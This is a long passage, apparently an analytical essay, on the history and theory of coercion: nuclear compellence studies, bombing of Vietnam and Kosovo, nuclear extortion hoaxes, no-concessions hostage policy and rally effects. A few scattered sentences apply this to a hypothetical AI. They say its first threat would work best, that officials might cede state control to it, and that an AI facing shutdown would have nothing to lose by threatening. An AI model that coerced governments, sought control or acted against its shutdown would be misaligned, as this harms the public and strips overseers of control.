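Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, found that in international crises from 1945 to 2000, nuclear states were more likely to prevail over non-nuclear ones, and that crises between the two ended sooner. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He argued that the side with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a war and could therefore run greater risks. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reported that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals as states without it.

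These researchers used the International Crisis Behavior database, whose compilers recorded who won each crisis, whether or not anyone had made a threat. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of its crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels, and the Soviet government condemned the operation. The database counts this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had demanded anything of the other. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a successful use of coercion, although Iraq rejected the ultimatum and American and allied troops had to drive its army out of Kuwait. The narrower definition is better for studying whether a threatened government gives in.

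Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that scholars had long accepted the database and that his finding held in several samples and under many checks. But Higgins and colleagues reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the link between superiority and victory did not hold up under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. The data cover only 20 crises, so a few coding decisions can change the result.

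Another post on Duck of Minerva identified a weakness in Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure too. A state without nuclear weapons might demand one island and get it three times out of ten. Once it has the bomb, it might demand two islands and get them just as often. Its success rate would not have changed, but its gains would have doubled. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states made harder demands, and found that only 51 percent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. This comparison covers the subject of the demands but not their size, so the objection still has some force.

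Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, suggest that the results also conflict because nuclear crises differ so much in how they work that any average will depend on which ones a researcher includes.

### The ten nuclear threats

Most of the cases in these studies involved no nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser found nuclear threats in only 12 percent of the pairs with a nuclear challenger on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list, 17 percent of Kroenig's pairs and 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's. They found ten cases between 1945 and 2002 in which a state demanded a change and signalled, in words or by moving its forces, that it might use nuclear weapons to get it. They published the final version in June 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*.

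| Year | Threatener | Target | Demand | Did the target give in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | They left, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
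| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | It did, very likely for other reasons |
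| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over twenty suspects | Very little, and briefly |

Three successes in ten is about the usual rate for threats of any kind. None of the three was a case of a government simply giving in to a threat of mass death. Japan had already lost its navy and two cities when it surrendered. In 1969 the Soviet government asked other countries how they would react if it attacked China's nuclear facilities, and the Chinese government agreed to talk about the border. Agreeing to talk was a small concession, and the two countries took decades to settle the dispute.

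In the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev removed Soviet missiles from Cuba after President Kennedy had blockaded it, prepared an invasion and put American nuclear forces on their second-highest level of alert. But Kennedy also promised not to invade, and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and historians still argue about whether this mattered. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, say Kennedy concluded it did not. They accuse advocates of superiority of assuming that weapons built to prevent an attack can also extract concessions.

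A failed threat from 1969 shows how much it matters to state a demand clearly. Richard Nixon ordered a nuclear alert, hoping that Soviet leaders would press North Vietnam to settle. He wanted the Soviets to notice it but not the American public, so he kept it small enough to look like a bluff. He also did not clearly connect it to his demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted.

Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record as a selection effect. A government that expects a nuclear threat and cares little about the dispute will give way before anyone makes the threat. The governments that do get threatened are therefore determined ones, so the outcome is hard to predict. A surprise threat should work better, because the target has not yet taken the weapon into account. Japan's leaders did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb, and Khrushchev had expected to install his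 missiles in secret. Ten cases are too few to confirm the theory, and some of them hardly qualify as nuclear threats. If the theory is right, though, a first threat from an AI might be more effective than later ones, since few governments would have planned for it.

### What bombing won from North Vietnam

In March 1965, President Johnson began bombing North Vietnam to make its leaders stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, resembled the pressure Schelling recommended for compellence. Johnson started with limited targets, added more over time and paused several times to see whether the North would negotiate, once for 37 days. Aircraft dropped about 640,000 tons of bombs on the North in three and a half years, but its leaders sent more soldiers south than before.

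North Vietnam agreed to talk in April 1968, after Johnson had stopped bombing most of the country. In October it accepted the South Vietnamese government's presence at the talks in return for a complete halt to the bombing. It conceded a meeting but kept its troops in the South.

North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery in the spring of 1972. Nixon responded with a new bombing campaign, Linebacker, and mined the port of Haiphong. In October the North's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, dropped his demand that a coalition replace President Nguyen Van Thieu's government in Saigon before a ceasefire. By then the Americans had stopped insisting that northern troops leave the South. Thieu rejected the agreement and the talks broke down, so Nixon sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days in December. By the North's count, the raids killed about 1,600 civilians. The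 agreement the two sides signed in January 1973 differed little from the October draft. John Negroponte, who had worked on the negotiations under Henry Kissinger, said that the Americans had bombed the North into accepting American concessions. Northern troops captured Saigon in April 1975.

*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) argues that Nixon got an agreement when Johnson could not because the North had changed how it fought. Guerrillas needed few supplies, so destroying roads and depots made little difference to them. By 1972 the North was fighting with tanks, which could not advance without fuel and ammunition, so bombing could defeat its strategy. Pape rules out other explanations because the North was as determined in 1972 as in 1965, while the Americans were less determined. Neither side's interests had changed, Northern civilians were less exposed to bombing, and the aircraft struck much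 the same kinds of military target.

Pape's explanation fits the collapse of the invasion, but Nixon was also asking for much less than Johnson had. The North could sign, keep its troops where they were, see the Americans leave and try again later. A smaller demand lowers *C* in the inequality, which alone would have made an agreement more likely.

### When bombs fell on South Vietnam's villages

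The United States dropped four times as many tons of bombs on South Vietnam, its own ally, as on the North. Commanders hoped to kill insurgents and persuade villagers that the government in Saigon would win. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because aircraft tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, separated the two effects by using a quirk in how American officials scored hamlets. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5. It rounded the score before printing it, and planners used the printed number to help choose where to bomb. A hamlet that scored 2.49 was therefore printed as a 2 and was more likely to be bombed than a nearly identical hamlet that scored 2.51 and was printed as a 3. Comparing hamlets on either side of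 such thresholds comes close to an experiment.

They checked that the hamlets had been similar before being scored, and found no sign that commanders used the scores to allocate ground troops. In 1969 officials calculated scores in a trial but did not distribute them, and that year hamlets just below a threshold fared no differently from those just above it.

Bombing strengthened the insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. Across all observations, 38 percent recorded one. The Viet Cong's political organisation was 25 points more likely to be active. Local government was 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and fewer children had access to primary school. The damage also lowered a hamlet's next security score, which made further bombing more likely.

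Political scientists call it hardening when people become less willing to concede after a threat or an attack. Dell and Querubin's result is good evidence of it, but the villagers had received no ultimatum they could obey to stop the bombs. They could also help the insurgents in secret, whereas a government under threat has to answer publicly. Hardening does not always follow an attack. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, in which insurgents attacked much less often from villages that Russian artillery had shelled. They also caution that their evidence cannot show what nuclear weapons would have done.

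### Pape's four strategies

Pape's book covers more than thirty air campaigns, with long chapters on Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Besides punishment and denial, he distinguishes two other strategies, risk and decapitation. A risk strategy threatens civilians, as punishment does, but raises the damage step by step so that the target can save what is left by conceding. A decapitation strategy attacks leaders and their communications.

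He counted a campaign as a success only if the target gave in well before complete defeat. He counted Germany in 1945 as a failure because Allied troops had to conquer it. He then compared the outcomes with how vulnerable the target's civilians and military plans were. He concluded that punishment with conventional bombs does not work, and that denial can work if it convinces the target's leaders that they cannot win by fighting on. Even then, he thought bombing near the battlefield, alongside ground troops, usually worked better than bombing factories and cities.

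Pape limited this claim to conventional wars, and Perkovich groups him with Kroenig among those who think nuclear superiority helps a state coerce others. The failure of city bombing is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who could kill most of a population.

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Horowitz and Reiter tested similar ideas on every attempt at coercion by air power they could identify from 1917 to 1999. They counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded, according to The Dish's blog post *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They used a statistical model to estimate each factor's effect on the chance of success while holding the others constant. Success was more likely when the target's military was vulnerable and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference.

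The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because they draw on many of the same campaigns. Researchers also have difficulty judging how vulnerable a military was when they already know how the campaign ended.

### Kosovo and Pape's critics

On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority. Many officials expected him to give in within days. Instead, his forces drove more than 800,000 people out of the province. NATO aircraft had trouble finding these troops, who were dispersed and hidden. NATO then bombed more bridges, power stations and factories in Serbia, and on 3 June Milosevic accepted its terms.

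This seems to contradict Pape, since attacks on troops achieved little and attacks on the country's infrastructure preceded the concession. Venable and Lukasik, who teach at an American air force college, argue in *'Bombing to Win' at 25* (2021) that Serbs believed NATO was deliberately bombing civilians as well as military targets, and that this convinced Milosevic that NATO was able and willing to destroy Serbia's infrastructure. They add that diplomatic and economic pressure contributed. Russia, Milosevic's main supporter, had joined in presenting the terms, and NATO governments were openly discussing an invasion. The prospect of an invasion would fit Pape's theory of denial.

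NATO had also changed its terms. Before the war, it had demanded that its troops be free to move throughout Yugoslavia. In June it limited them to Kosovo, which came under United Nations administration but legally remained part of Yugoslavia. Milosevic lost control of the province but stayed in office until his citizens forced him out the next year. Sechser and Fuhrmann nevertheless list the demand over Kosovo as a failed threat, because he gave in only after NATO used force.

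Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman used Kosovo to argue that Pape gave bombing too little credit for strengthening other kinds of pressure. It makes little sense to ask what air power achieves alone if a leader is also losing allies and expecting an invasion. John Warden, an air force planner, thought Pape undervalued attacks on leaders, and the analyst Barry Watts thought Pape left too little room for chance. Venable and Lukasik add that Pape's categories overlap, since bombing a power station can both disable air defences and leave families without electricity.

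These criticisms weaken the claim that only denial works, but they do not support Douhet's prediction that bombed civilians would force their rulers to surrender. Venable and Lukasik agree with Pape that bombing is unlikely to cause a revolt, especially in a totalitarian state.

### Threats from people whom nobody could find

Much of Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation depends on states being able to retaliate against each other. Someone hiding with a bomb would have less to fear from retaliation. In his 1982 essay *Thinking about Nuclear Terrorism*, Schelling expected that an organisation other than a government might obtain a few nuclear weapons within a decade or two, and that it would find them more useful for influence than for killing. It would first have to prove that it had them. It might then behave much like a small nuclear state, using the weapons to deter attacks.

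American officials had already dealt with dozens of anonymous nuclear threats. In 1970, a note to the authorities in Orlando, Florida, demanded a million dollars and safe passage out of the country, and included a drawing of a hydrogen bomb. Police traced it to a fourteen-year-old boy. In 1974, someone threatened to explode a bomb in Boston unless paid $200,000, but never came for the money. After that, the government set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of scientists who could search a city with radiation detectors. The next year, an extortionist demanded $500,000 and claimed to have placed a device at a Union Oil Company site in California. The team found nothing, and the FBI made an arrest.

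Officials investigated these cases as crimes. They checked whether any nuclear material was missing, and by the late 1970s specialists were assessing whether the technical details and language of each letter were plausible. If agents arranged a payment, they did so to catch the sender.

One extortionist did have nuclear material, about 65 kilograms of low-enriched uranium that he stole in 1979 while he was a temporary worker at a fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. He sent the manager a sample with a demand for $100,000 and threatened to scatter some of the rest in a city. The material could not have made a bomb, and the FBI arrested him within days. The sample proved that the threat was partly real, but it also showed investigators where to look. Any hidden threatener faces this difficulty of revealing enough to be credible without being caught.

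The record shows that officials are good at recognising bluffs, but nobody who made these threats had a real device, so the record doesn't show what officials would do about one they could not find.

### The demands that targets refused

Governments have been most reluctant to give up home territory or power. Pape argues that defenders usually value their homeland far more than an attacker does, and will endure more to keep it. Pauly's point about regime change fits Panama, where Manuel Noriega stayed in power in 1989 until American troops invaded.

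Haiti was an exception. In 1994 its military rulers agreed to restore the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, while American paratroopers were already on their way. They received an amnesty, and their leader went into exile in Panama. Regime survival may therefore matter less to rulers than their own safety. Officials might be more willing to yield control of a state to an AI if it offered to spare them personally, although this would do nothing for the people they governed.

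Sometimes governments refused demands they could easily have met. North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968 and held its crew for eleven months, even though the United States had nuclear weapons and sent a fleet to the area. It released the 82 survivors after an American general signed an apology, which he disowned aloud just before signing.

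## 1972 to 1988: Governments adopt the no-concessions rule and break it

Few governments received a nuclear ultimatum, but from about 1969 hostage-takers forced dozens of governments to choose between meeting a demand and risking hostages' lives. Fewer people were at risk than in a bombed city, but the captors could clearly carry out their threats, and officials had only hours or days to answer. Several governments announced that they would never give in, but some did within a few years.

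In September 1972, Black September, a covert Palestinian group, seized eleven members of the Israeli team at the Munich Olympics and demanded that Israel free more than 200 prisoners. Israel refused. All eleven Israelis died, nine of them during a bungled German rescue. On 29 October, hijackers of a Lufthansa airliner demanded the three attackers who had survived, and West Germany handed them over the same day.

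### How one answer became American policy

American officials at first expected the host country to do whatever was needed to free a kidnapped diplomat. When guerrillas seized the American ambassador to Brazil in September 1969, Brazil freed fifteen prisoners in exchange for him, and several other Latin American governments made similar exchanges with tacit American approval. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes these early cases, which he began studying at the RAND Corporation in 1972. In 1970 Uruguay refused to exchange 150 prisoners for Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser. American officials considered paying his kidnappers a ransom disguised as a reward for information, and urged Uruguay to threaten to execute captured guerrillas. The kidnappers killed Mitrione after ten days.

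On 1 March 1973 eight Black September gunmen burst into a diplomatic reception at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum, Sudan. They took five diplomats hostage, including the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, his departing deputy, Curtis Moore, and a Belgian, Guy Eid. They demanded the release of prisoners in Jordan, Israel and West Germany, and of Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. Sudanese ministers negotiated by telephone and bullhorn, and the gunmen extended their deadline three times. According to a Middle East Quarterly review of a book on the crisis, American officials seemed to hope that the gunmen would give up in return for safe passage, as others had in Bangkok the previous December.

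The next day a reporter asked President Nixon about the demands, and about Sirhan in particular. According to *The President's News Conference* (1973), Nixon said that a senior diplomat was on his way and that the government would do everything it could, "but we will not pay blackmail." The captors heard the news on the radio. At nine that evening, Khartoum time, they took Noel, Moore and Eid to the basement and machine-gunned them. The captors surrendered thirty-four hours later and released the other hostages unharmed.

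Some diplomats blamed Nixon for the deaths. Robert Fritts, whom the State Department had sent to replace Moore, discussed the charge in an oral history interview, ADST's *The Terrorist Attack on the Saudi Embassy* (2013). "I have no proof either way. Nobody does," he said, but he thought Black September had meant to kill Moore from the outset, to restore its credibility after an earlier failure. *The Seizure of the Saudi Arabian Embassy in Khartoum*, a secret American study of June 1973, supports his view. According to its summary, the group's leaders had not expected to get their main prisoner back, and one of their chief aims was to strike at the United States. The CIA's copy (1986) also contains the judgment that the captors seem to have planned from the beginning to murder the two Americans. But the analysts also wrote that the captors killed only after becoming convinced that nobody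 would meet their demands. If the captors did mean to kill regardless, *q* in the inequality was nearly as high as *p*, and a concession would have achieved little.

A Sudanese court convicted the killers and sentenced them to life in prison. Sudan soon commuted the sentences, then handed the men to the Palestine Liberation Organization, which flew them to Cairo. Egypt kept them under increasingly loose house arrest until, as Fritts put it, they "evaporated."

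Nixon had answered a question about one assassin, whom no president could have released. Jenkins writes that officials turned the answer into a general rule without reviewing the alternatives. The rule was popular. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* for 3 March shows that the president and his press secretary discussed a New York Times editorial supporting his statement. Secretary of State William Rogers slammed his fist into his palm as he told colleagues that the country needed a "masculine policy." Many diplomats disagreed because they thought a government that posted them to dangerous places owed them some help if they were kidnapped.

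### RAND's study of kidnappings

In 1972 the State Department asked RAND for advice on how to bargain for hostages. Jenkins and his colleagues wrote case studies of incidents in nine countries and compared policies of strict refusal, flexibility and putting the hostages' safety first. In 1975 Jenkins and Ralph Strauch reported finding little correlation between a government's policy and whether kidnappings continued.

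Events in South America alone gave them good reason to doubt the rule. Brazil conceded every time, and the number of prisoners that kidnappers demanded for an ambassador rose from 15 in September 1969 to 40 and then 70 by the end of 1970. Uruguay refused, but its guerrillas, the Tupamaros, went on kidnapping. They held the British ambassador for eight months and then let him go, saying they no longer needed him because 106 of their comrades had escaped from prison. British officials counted this as a success for refusal until 2002, when a newspaper reported that somebody had secretly paid £42,000. When Argentina's government refused, kidnappers turned to companies, whose ransom payments grew from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

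By the mid-1970s kidnappings had fallen in all three countries, because the police and armed forces had crushed the groups responsible, often with torture and death squads. Jenkins concluded that what happens to kidnappers matters more than what governments concede to them. But RAND had only a handful of countries to compare. Each was repressing its guerrillas while it applied its policy on concessions, so RAND could not separate the two effects. The rising demands in Brazil look like *F*, the cost of further demands. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal prevents it. Later statistical tests with more data have reached conflicting results.

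Jenkins had several "frank exchanges" about the findings with Henry Kissinger, who succeeded Rogers in 1973. The rule stayed.

### West Germany: from Lorenz to Schleyer

On 27 February 1975, three days before an election in West Berlin, a left-wing group called the 2 June Movement kidnapped Peter Lorenz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for mayor. It demanded the release of six prisoners, none of them convicted of murder. Lorenz's party leader, Helmut Kohl, and the Social Democratic mayor, Klaus Schütz, both wanted to make the exchange. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who had a high fever, agreed. One prisoner declined to go, and the other five flew to South Yemen. The kidnappers released Lorenz unhurt. Schmidt later called the exchange a mistake. Rolf Heissler, one of the freed prisoners, later murdered two Dutch customs officers, and another of the five shot and wounded Swiss border guards.

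Seven weeks after Lorenz's release, six members of the Red Army Faction, a more violent group, seized the West German embassy in Stockholm with about a dozen hostages. They demanded the release of 26 prisoners, including the group's founders. Schmidt refused, with the opposition's support. The gunmen shot two diplomats dead before their explosives went off by accident, killing one gunman and allowing the other hostages to escape.

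In September 1977 the same group ambushed Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, in Cologne. It killed his driver and three policemen and demanded the release of eleven prisoners. For six weeks the government pretended to negotiate while the police searched for him. Schleyer's family wanted the exchange, and his son asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order it. The court refused on 16 October. It held that the state must protect every citizen's life but must remain free to choose how, because terrorists could otherwise calculate its response in advance. Schmidt and his wife had put on record that if they were kidnapped, the government should not exchange prisoners for them either.

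By then Palestinian allies of the kidnappers had hijacked a Lufthansa airliner with 86 passengers and five crew, raising the number of hostages from one to 92. The hijackers murdered the captain. On 18 October, German commandos stormed the aircraft in Mogadishu, Somalia, and rescued all the remaining hostages on board. Three of the prisoners killed themselves in their cells that night, and the kidnappers murdered Schleyer.

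After Schmidt's refusal, West German terrorists did not kidnap anyone else to bargain for prisoners. They may have learned from it that such kidnappings were useless, but the group had also lost its leaders. It continued to kill officials and businessmen until 1991, so any deterrent effect was limited to hostage-taking.

### Japan and Israel

In August 1975 the Japanese Red Army, a small group based in the Middle East, seized about fifty people, including the American consul, at an office building in Kuala Lumpur. Japan freed five prisoners to save the hostages. On 28 September 1977, five members of the group hijacked a Japan Air Lines flight with 156 people aboard and forced it to land in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Japan had released at least two of the hijackers in 1975.

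The hijackers demanded nine more prisoners and six million dollars. They threatened to first kill an American banker who was a friend of President Carter. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda said that a human life weighed more than the earth, and the cabinet paid. The justice minister resigned in protest. Three of the prisoners chose to stay in jail, and the other six flew to Dhaka with the money. The hijackers released their hostages in groups as they flew on to Algeria, and none of the hostages died. An American court later convicted one of the six, Tsutomu Shirosaki, over a mortar attack on the American embassy in Jakarta in 1986.

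Fukuda faced foreign criticism, which grew when the Mogadishu rescue succeeded barely two weeks later. Japan set up a special police unit for hijackings that year. In 1978 it joined six other large economies in threatening to cut air links with countries that sheltered hijackers. Japan changed its policy because of the consequences of two concessions, as West Germany had after one.

Israeli governments had often been ready to trade prisoners for hostages, despite their reputation for refusing. In May 1974 gunmen held more than a hundred people, most of them schoolchildren, in a school at Ma'alot, and the cabinet agreed to release prisoners in exchange for them. The talks broke down over the details, soldiers stormed the school, and more than twenty children died.

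On 27 June 1976 two Palestinians and two Germans hijacked an Air France flight from Tel Aviv and took it to Entebbe, Uganda, where President Idi Amin helped them. They demanded the release of 53 prisoners, 40 of whom were in Israeli jails. They released most of the non-Israelis and kept 106 people. The hostages' relatives demonstrated for an exchange. Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin thought that Israel had to negotiate if it could not mount a rescue, while Defence Minister Shimon Peres argued against giving in. On 1 July the cabinet voted to negotiate, which won a three-day extension of the deadline, and the army used the time to prepare a raid. On the night of 3 July commandos flew to Entebbe and freed 102 hostages. Three hostages died in the raid, and Ugandans later murdered a fourth, an elderly woman who had been in hospital. The government had agreed to bargain before it had a workable rescue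 plan, although most people remember Entebbe as proof that refusal works.

Rescues often went worse than this. Jenkins cites a RAND study of 77 hostage incidents in which 79 percent of hostage deaths occurred during rescue attempts.

In May 1985 Israel released 1,150 prisoners for three soldiers whom a Palestinian faction had held since the war in Lebanon. One soldier's mother had campaigned persistently for his release. Peres, by then prime minister, and Rabin, the defence minister, had no known way to reach the soldiers. The freed prisoners included the surviving gunman from a massacre of 26 people at Tel Aviv's airport in 1972, and Ahmed Yassin, who co-founded Hamas two years later. Many Israelis later blamed the exchange for strengthening the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987.

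### Reagan and the arms for Iran

Less than a month after Israel's exchange, Lebanese Shia gunmen hijacked TWA flight 847 between Athens and Rome. They murdered an American navy diver and took the aircraft to Beirut, where they and their allies held 39 men. They demanded that Israel release 766 Lebanese prisoners. President Reagan said that month, "America will never make concessions to terrorists" (quoted in Gilbert 2019, *'No Concessions'?*).

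The crisis lasted seventeen days. Israel released 31 of the prisoners during it, about 300 more three days after the last hostages left Beirut, and the rest by September. The Israeli and American governments denied that the releases were connected to the hijacking. Israel had already planned to free the men as it withdrew from Lebanon, which made the denial easier to defend. According to Jenkins, the United States also promised not to retaliate against Lebanon. The hijackers got what they had asked for, but the United States had formally kept its no-concessions rule because it was Israel that released the prisoners.

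That June, kidnappers linked to Iran were also holding seven Americans in Lebanon. One of them, the CIA's station chief in Beirut, died in captivity at about that time. Over the next seventeen months, Reagan's officials secretly arranged weapons sales to Iran. They hoped Iran would get the hostages released, and they also hoped to improve relations with Iranian officials they thought moderate.

| Period | In public | In secret |
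|---|---|---|
| June to September 1985 | Reagan rules out concessions and includes Iran in a "confederation of terrorist states" | Israel sends Iran 504 American anti-tank missiles; the captors free Benjamin Weir |
| January and February 1986 | American diplomats press other countries not to sell Iran weapons | Reagan authorises direct sales; Iran gets 1,000 missiles; the captors free nobody |
| May to July 1986 | Seven leaders meeting in Tokyo agree not to export arms to states that sponsor terrorism | Reagan's former security adviser flies to Tehran with missile parts; the captors free Lawrence Jenco |
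| September to November 1986 | Reagan says that the United States "did not trade weapons or anything else for hostages" | Kidnappers take three more Americans; Iran gets 500 more missiles; the captors free David Jacobsen |

A Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings on 3 November 1986. In March 1987, Reagan told the public that in his heart he still believed he had not traded arms for hostages, but that "the facts and the evidence" showed he had.

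The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the secretary of state, George Shultz, had opposed the sales. Weinberger's notes of a meeting in December 1985 record Reagan saying that he could answer a charge of breaking the law, but not a charge that he had passed up a chance to free the hostages. In RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Jenkins calls hostage situations "political kryptonite." Many people thought President Carter had lost the 1980 election partly because he could not free the Americans whom Iranians had seized at the embassy in Tehran.

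The captors freed three Americans during the dealings and kidnapped three others in September and October 1986. Jenkins calls this a "bank account" of hostages. The captors had taken no Americans between June 1985 and September 1986. The early shipments may have led them to hold back, or they may have had enough hostages to trade. In January 1987, after the dealings had come to light, gunmen seized three more Americans, all teachers, in Beirut.

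The kidnappers had also wanted Kuwait to free seventeen men it had jailed for bombings in 1983. Kuwait kept to the no-concessions rule and refused throughout, even when hijackers murdered passengers on its airliners in 1984 and 1988. Most of the prisoners got out when Iraq invaded in 1990, and the last American hostages in Lebanon came home in December 1991. Kuwait's refusal did not bring anyone's hostages home sooner.

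### Why a sincere pledge may fail

The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance that an attempt to take hostages will fail. A terrorist group then estimates how likely an attempt is to fail and how likely the government is to give in, and attacks only if it expects to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, hostages and a concession, or hostages and no concession.

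To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the group has an even chance of seizing hostages. It values a concession at 10 and loses 4 if the attempt fails, because its members die or go to jail. Its expected gain from an attempt is half of what it expects to get from holding hostages, minus 2 for the chance of failure.

| The group's expectations | Expected gain | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|
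| It believes the pledge and wants only its demand | 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2 | No |
| It thinks there is an even chance of a concession | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = +0.5 | Yes |
| It believes the pledge, but values the publicity at 5 | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = +0.5 | Yes |
| It thinks there is an even chance of a concession, but better guards cut its chance of success to a quarter | 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 4 = −1.75 | No |

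A pledge therefore deters a group only if the group believes it and gains little from being refused. A group that valued martyrdom might attack whatever the government did, since it would count even a failed attempt as a gain. Black September seems to have gained from refusal in Khartoum, because the murders made its later threats more believable. An attacker that only wants its demand met is easier to deter, as long as it has something to lose. An AI that expected engineers to shut it down anyway might have nothing to lose, and then even a small chance of a concession would make a threat worthwhile.

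Protection can work where a no-concessions pledge does not, as in the last row, though groups may switch to easier targets. Sandler and Arce report that hijackings fell and kidnappings rose when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973.

The other difficulty is that the government makes its pledge before it knows whom the group will seize. Suppose it rates the harm of conceding at 20, counting the freed prisoners and the kidnappings that would follow. It refuses if the hostage is a junior official whose death it rates at 8, but concedes if the hostages are a hundred schoolchildren whose deaths it rates at 50. It may have meant its pledge, but in the second case it does better by breaking it. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent.

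If one kidnapping in ten involved hostages this valuable, a group that picked its victims at random would expect a concession only a tenth of the time. Its expected gain would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1.5, so it would not attempt a kidnapping. A group that could choose its victims would target the schoolchildren and expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or +3. A pledge that the government would keep nine times out of ten could therefore fail completely against a group that knew which hostages to take.

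Lorenz, the children at Ma'alot and the soldiers in Lebanon fit this account, but Schleyer fits it less well. He was one of the most prominent men in West Germany, yet Schmidt refused to trade for him after seeing what some of the prisoners freed in the Lorenz exchange went on to do. Nixon refused to trade for an ambassador because the demand included Robert Kennedy's killer. The value of the hostages determines whether a government concedes only if the harm from conceding stays the same, and governments revise their estimate of that harm as they learn.

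To make the pledge hold, a government would need to face worse consequences for breaking it. Sandler and Arce suggest a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment. In the example, a penalty of 40 would raise the government's loss from conceding from 20 to 60, and it would refuse even when the hostages were schoolchildren. Few politicians would want to vote for that, and the German court thought that the state should keep its freedom to choose. Even without such a law, a government that expects many kidnappings has some incentive to protect its reputation, which Lapan and Sandler included in a multi-round version of the model. Secrecy weakens that incentive. Reagan could hide his concessions from American voters for over a year, but the Iranians and the kidnappers, whom the rule was supposed to deter, knew about each shipment.

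## From 1970: Rallies round the leader, and voters after terrorist attacks

After Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Carter's approval rating rose from 38 to 51 percent, although he had not freed the hostages. Political scientists call a short-lived rise in a leader's approval during an international crisis a rally effect. If publics always rallied, a government could refuse an extortionist's demand without fearing its voters, at least for some weeks.

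### How Mueller measured rallies

The American political scientist John Mueller named the effect in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He wanted to explain why presidents' approval ratings, which Gallup had measured since the 1940s, rose and fell. He defined a rally event as one that was international, involved the United States and particularly the president directly, and was "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused," whether or not approval rose. The definition covered sudden military interventions, major diplomatic actions, technological shocks such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, summits with Soviet leaders, and major developments in ongoing wars.

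For each poll, Mueller calculated the time since the latest event of this kind. He then used a statistical model to separate its effect on approval from the effects of unemployment, war and the president's time in office. Approval fell as more time passed after an event. Whether the event was good or bad for the country made little difference.

Mueller also counted the start of every presidential term as a rally event, which inflated his result because new presidents are usually popular anyway. The political scientist Samuel Kernell dropped the inaugurations and assumed that a rally fades to nothing over five months. According to *Kernell*, Brown's notes on his article, the link between rallies and approval then turned negative for Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson and was only weakly positive for Kennedy and Nixon. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) describes a later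 test by Richard Brody, who added the presidents from Nixon to Reagan. In Brody's test, summits and developments in continuing wars lowered approval as often as they raised it, but approval rose after more than three quarters of the 45 interventions, diplomatic actions and technological shocks.

A few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gallup (2001) listed all sixteen events since 1941 that had raised a president's approval by ten points or more. These are some of them:

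| Event | Approval before | Approval after | Duration of the rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 72% | 84% | 30 weeks |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 61% | 74% | 31 weeks |
| Johnson halts most bombing of North Vietnam, 1968 | 36% | 50% | 19 weeks |
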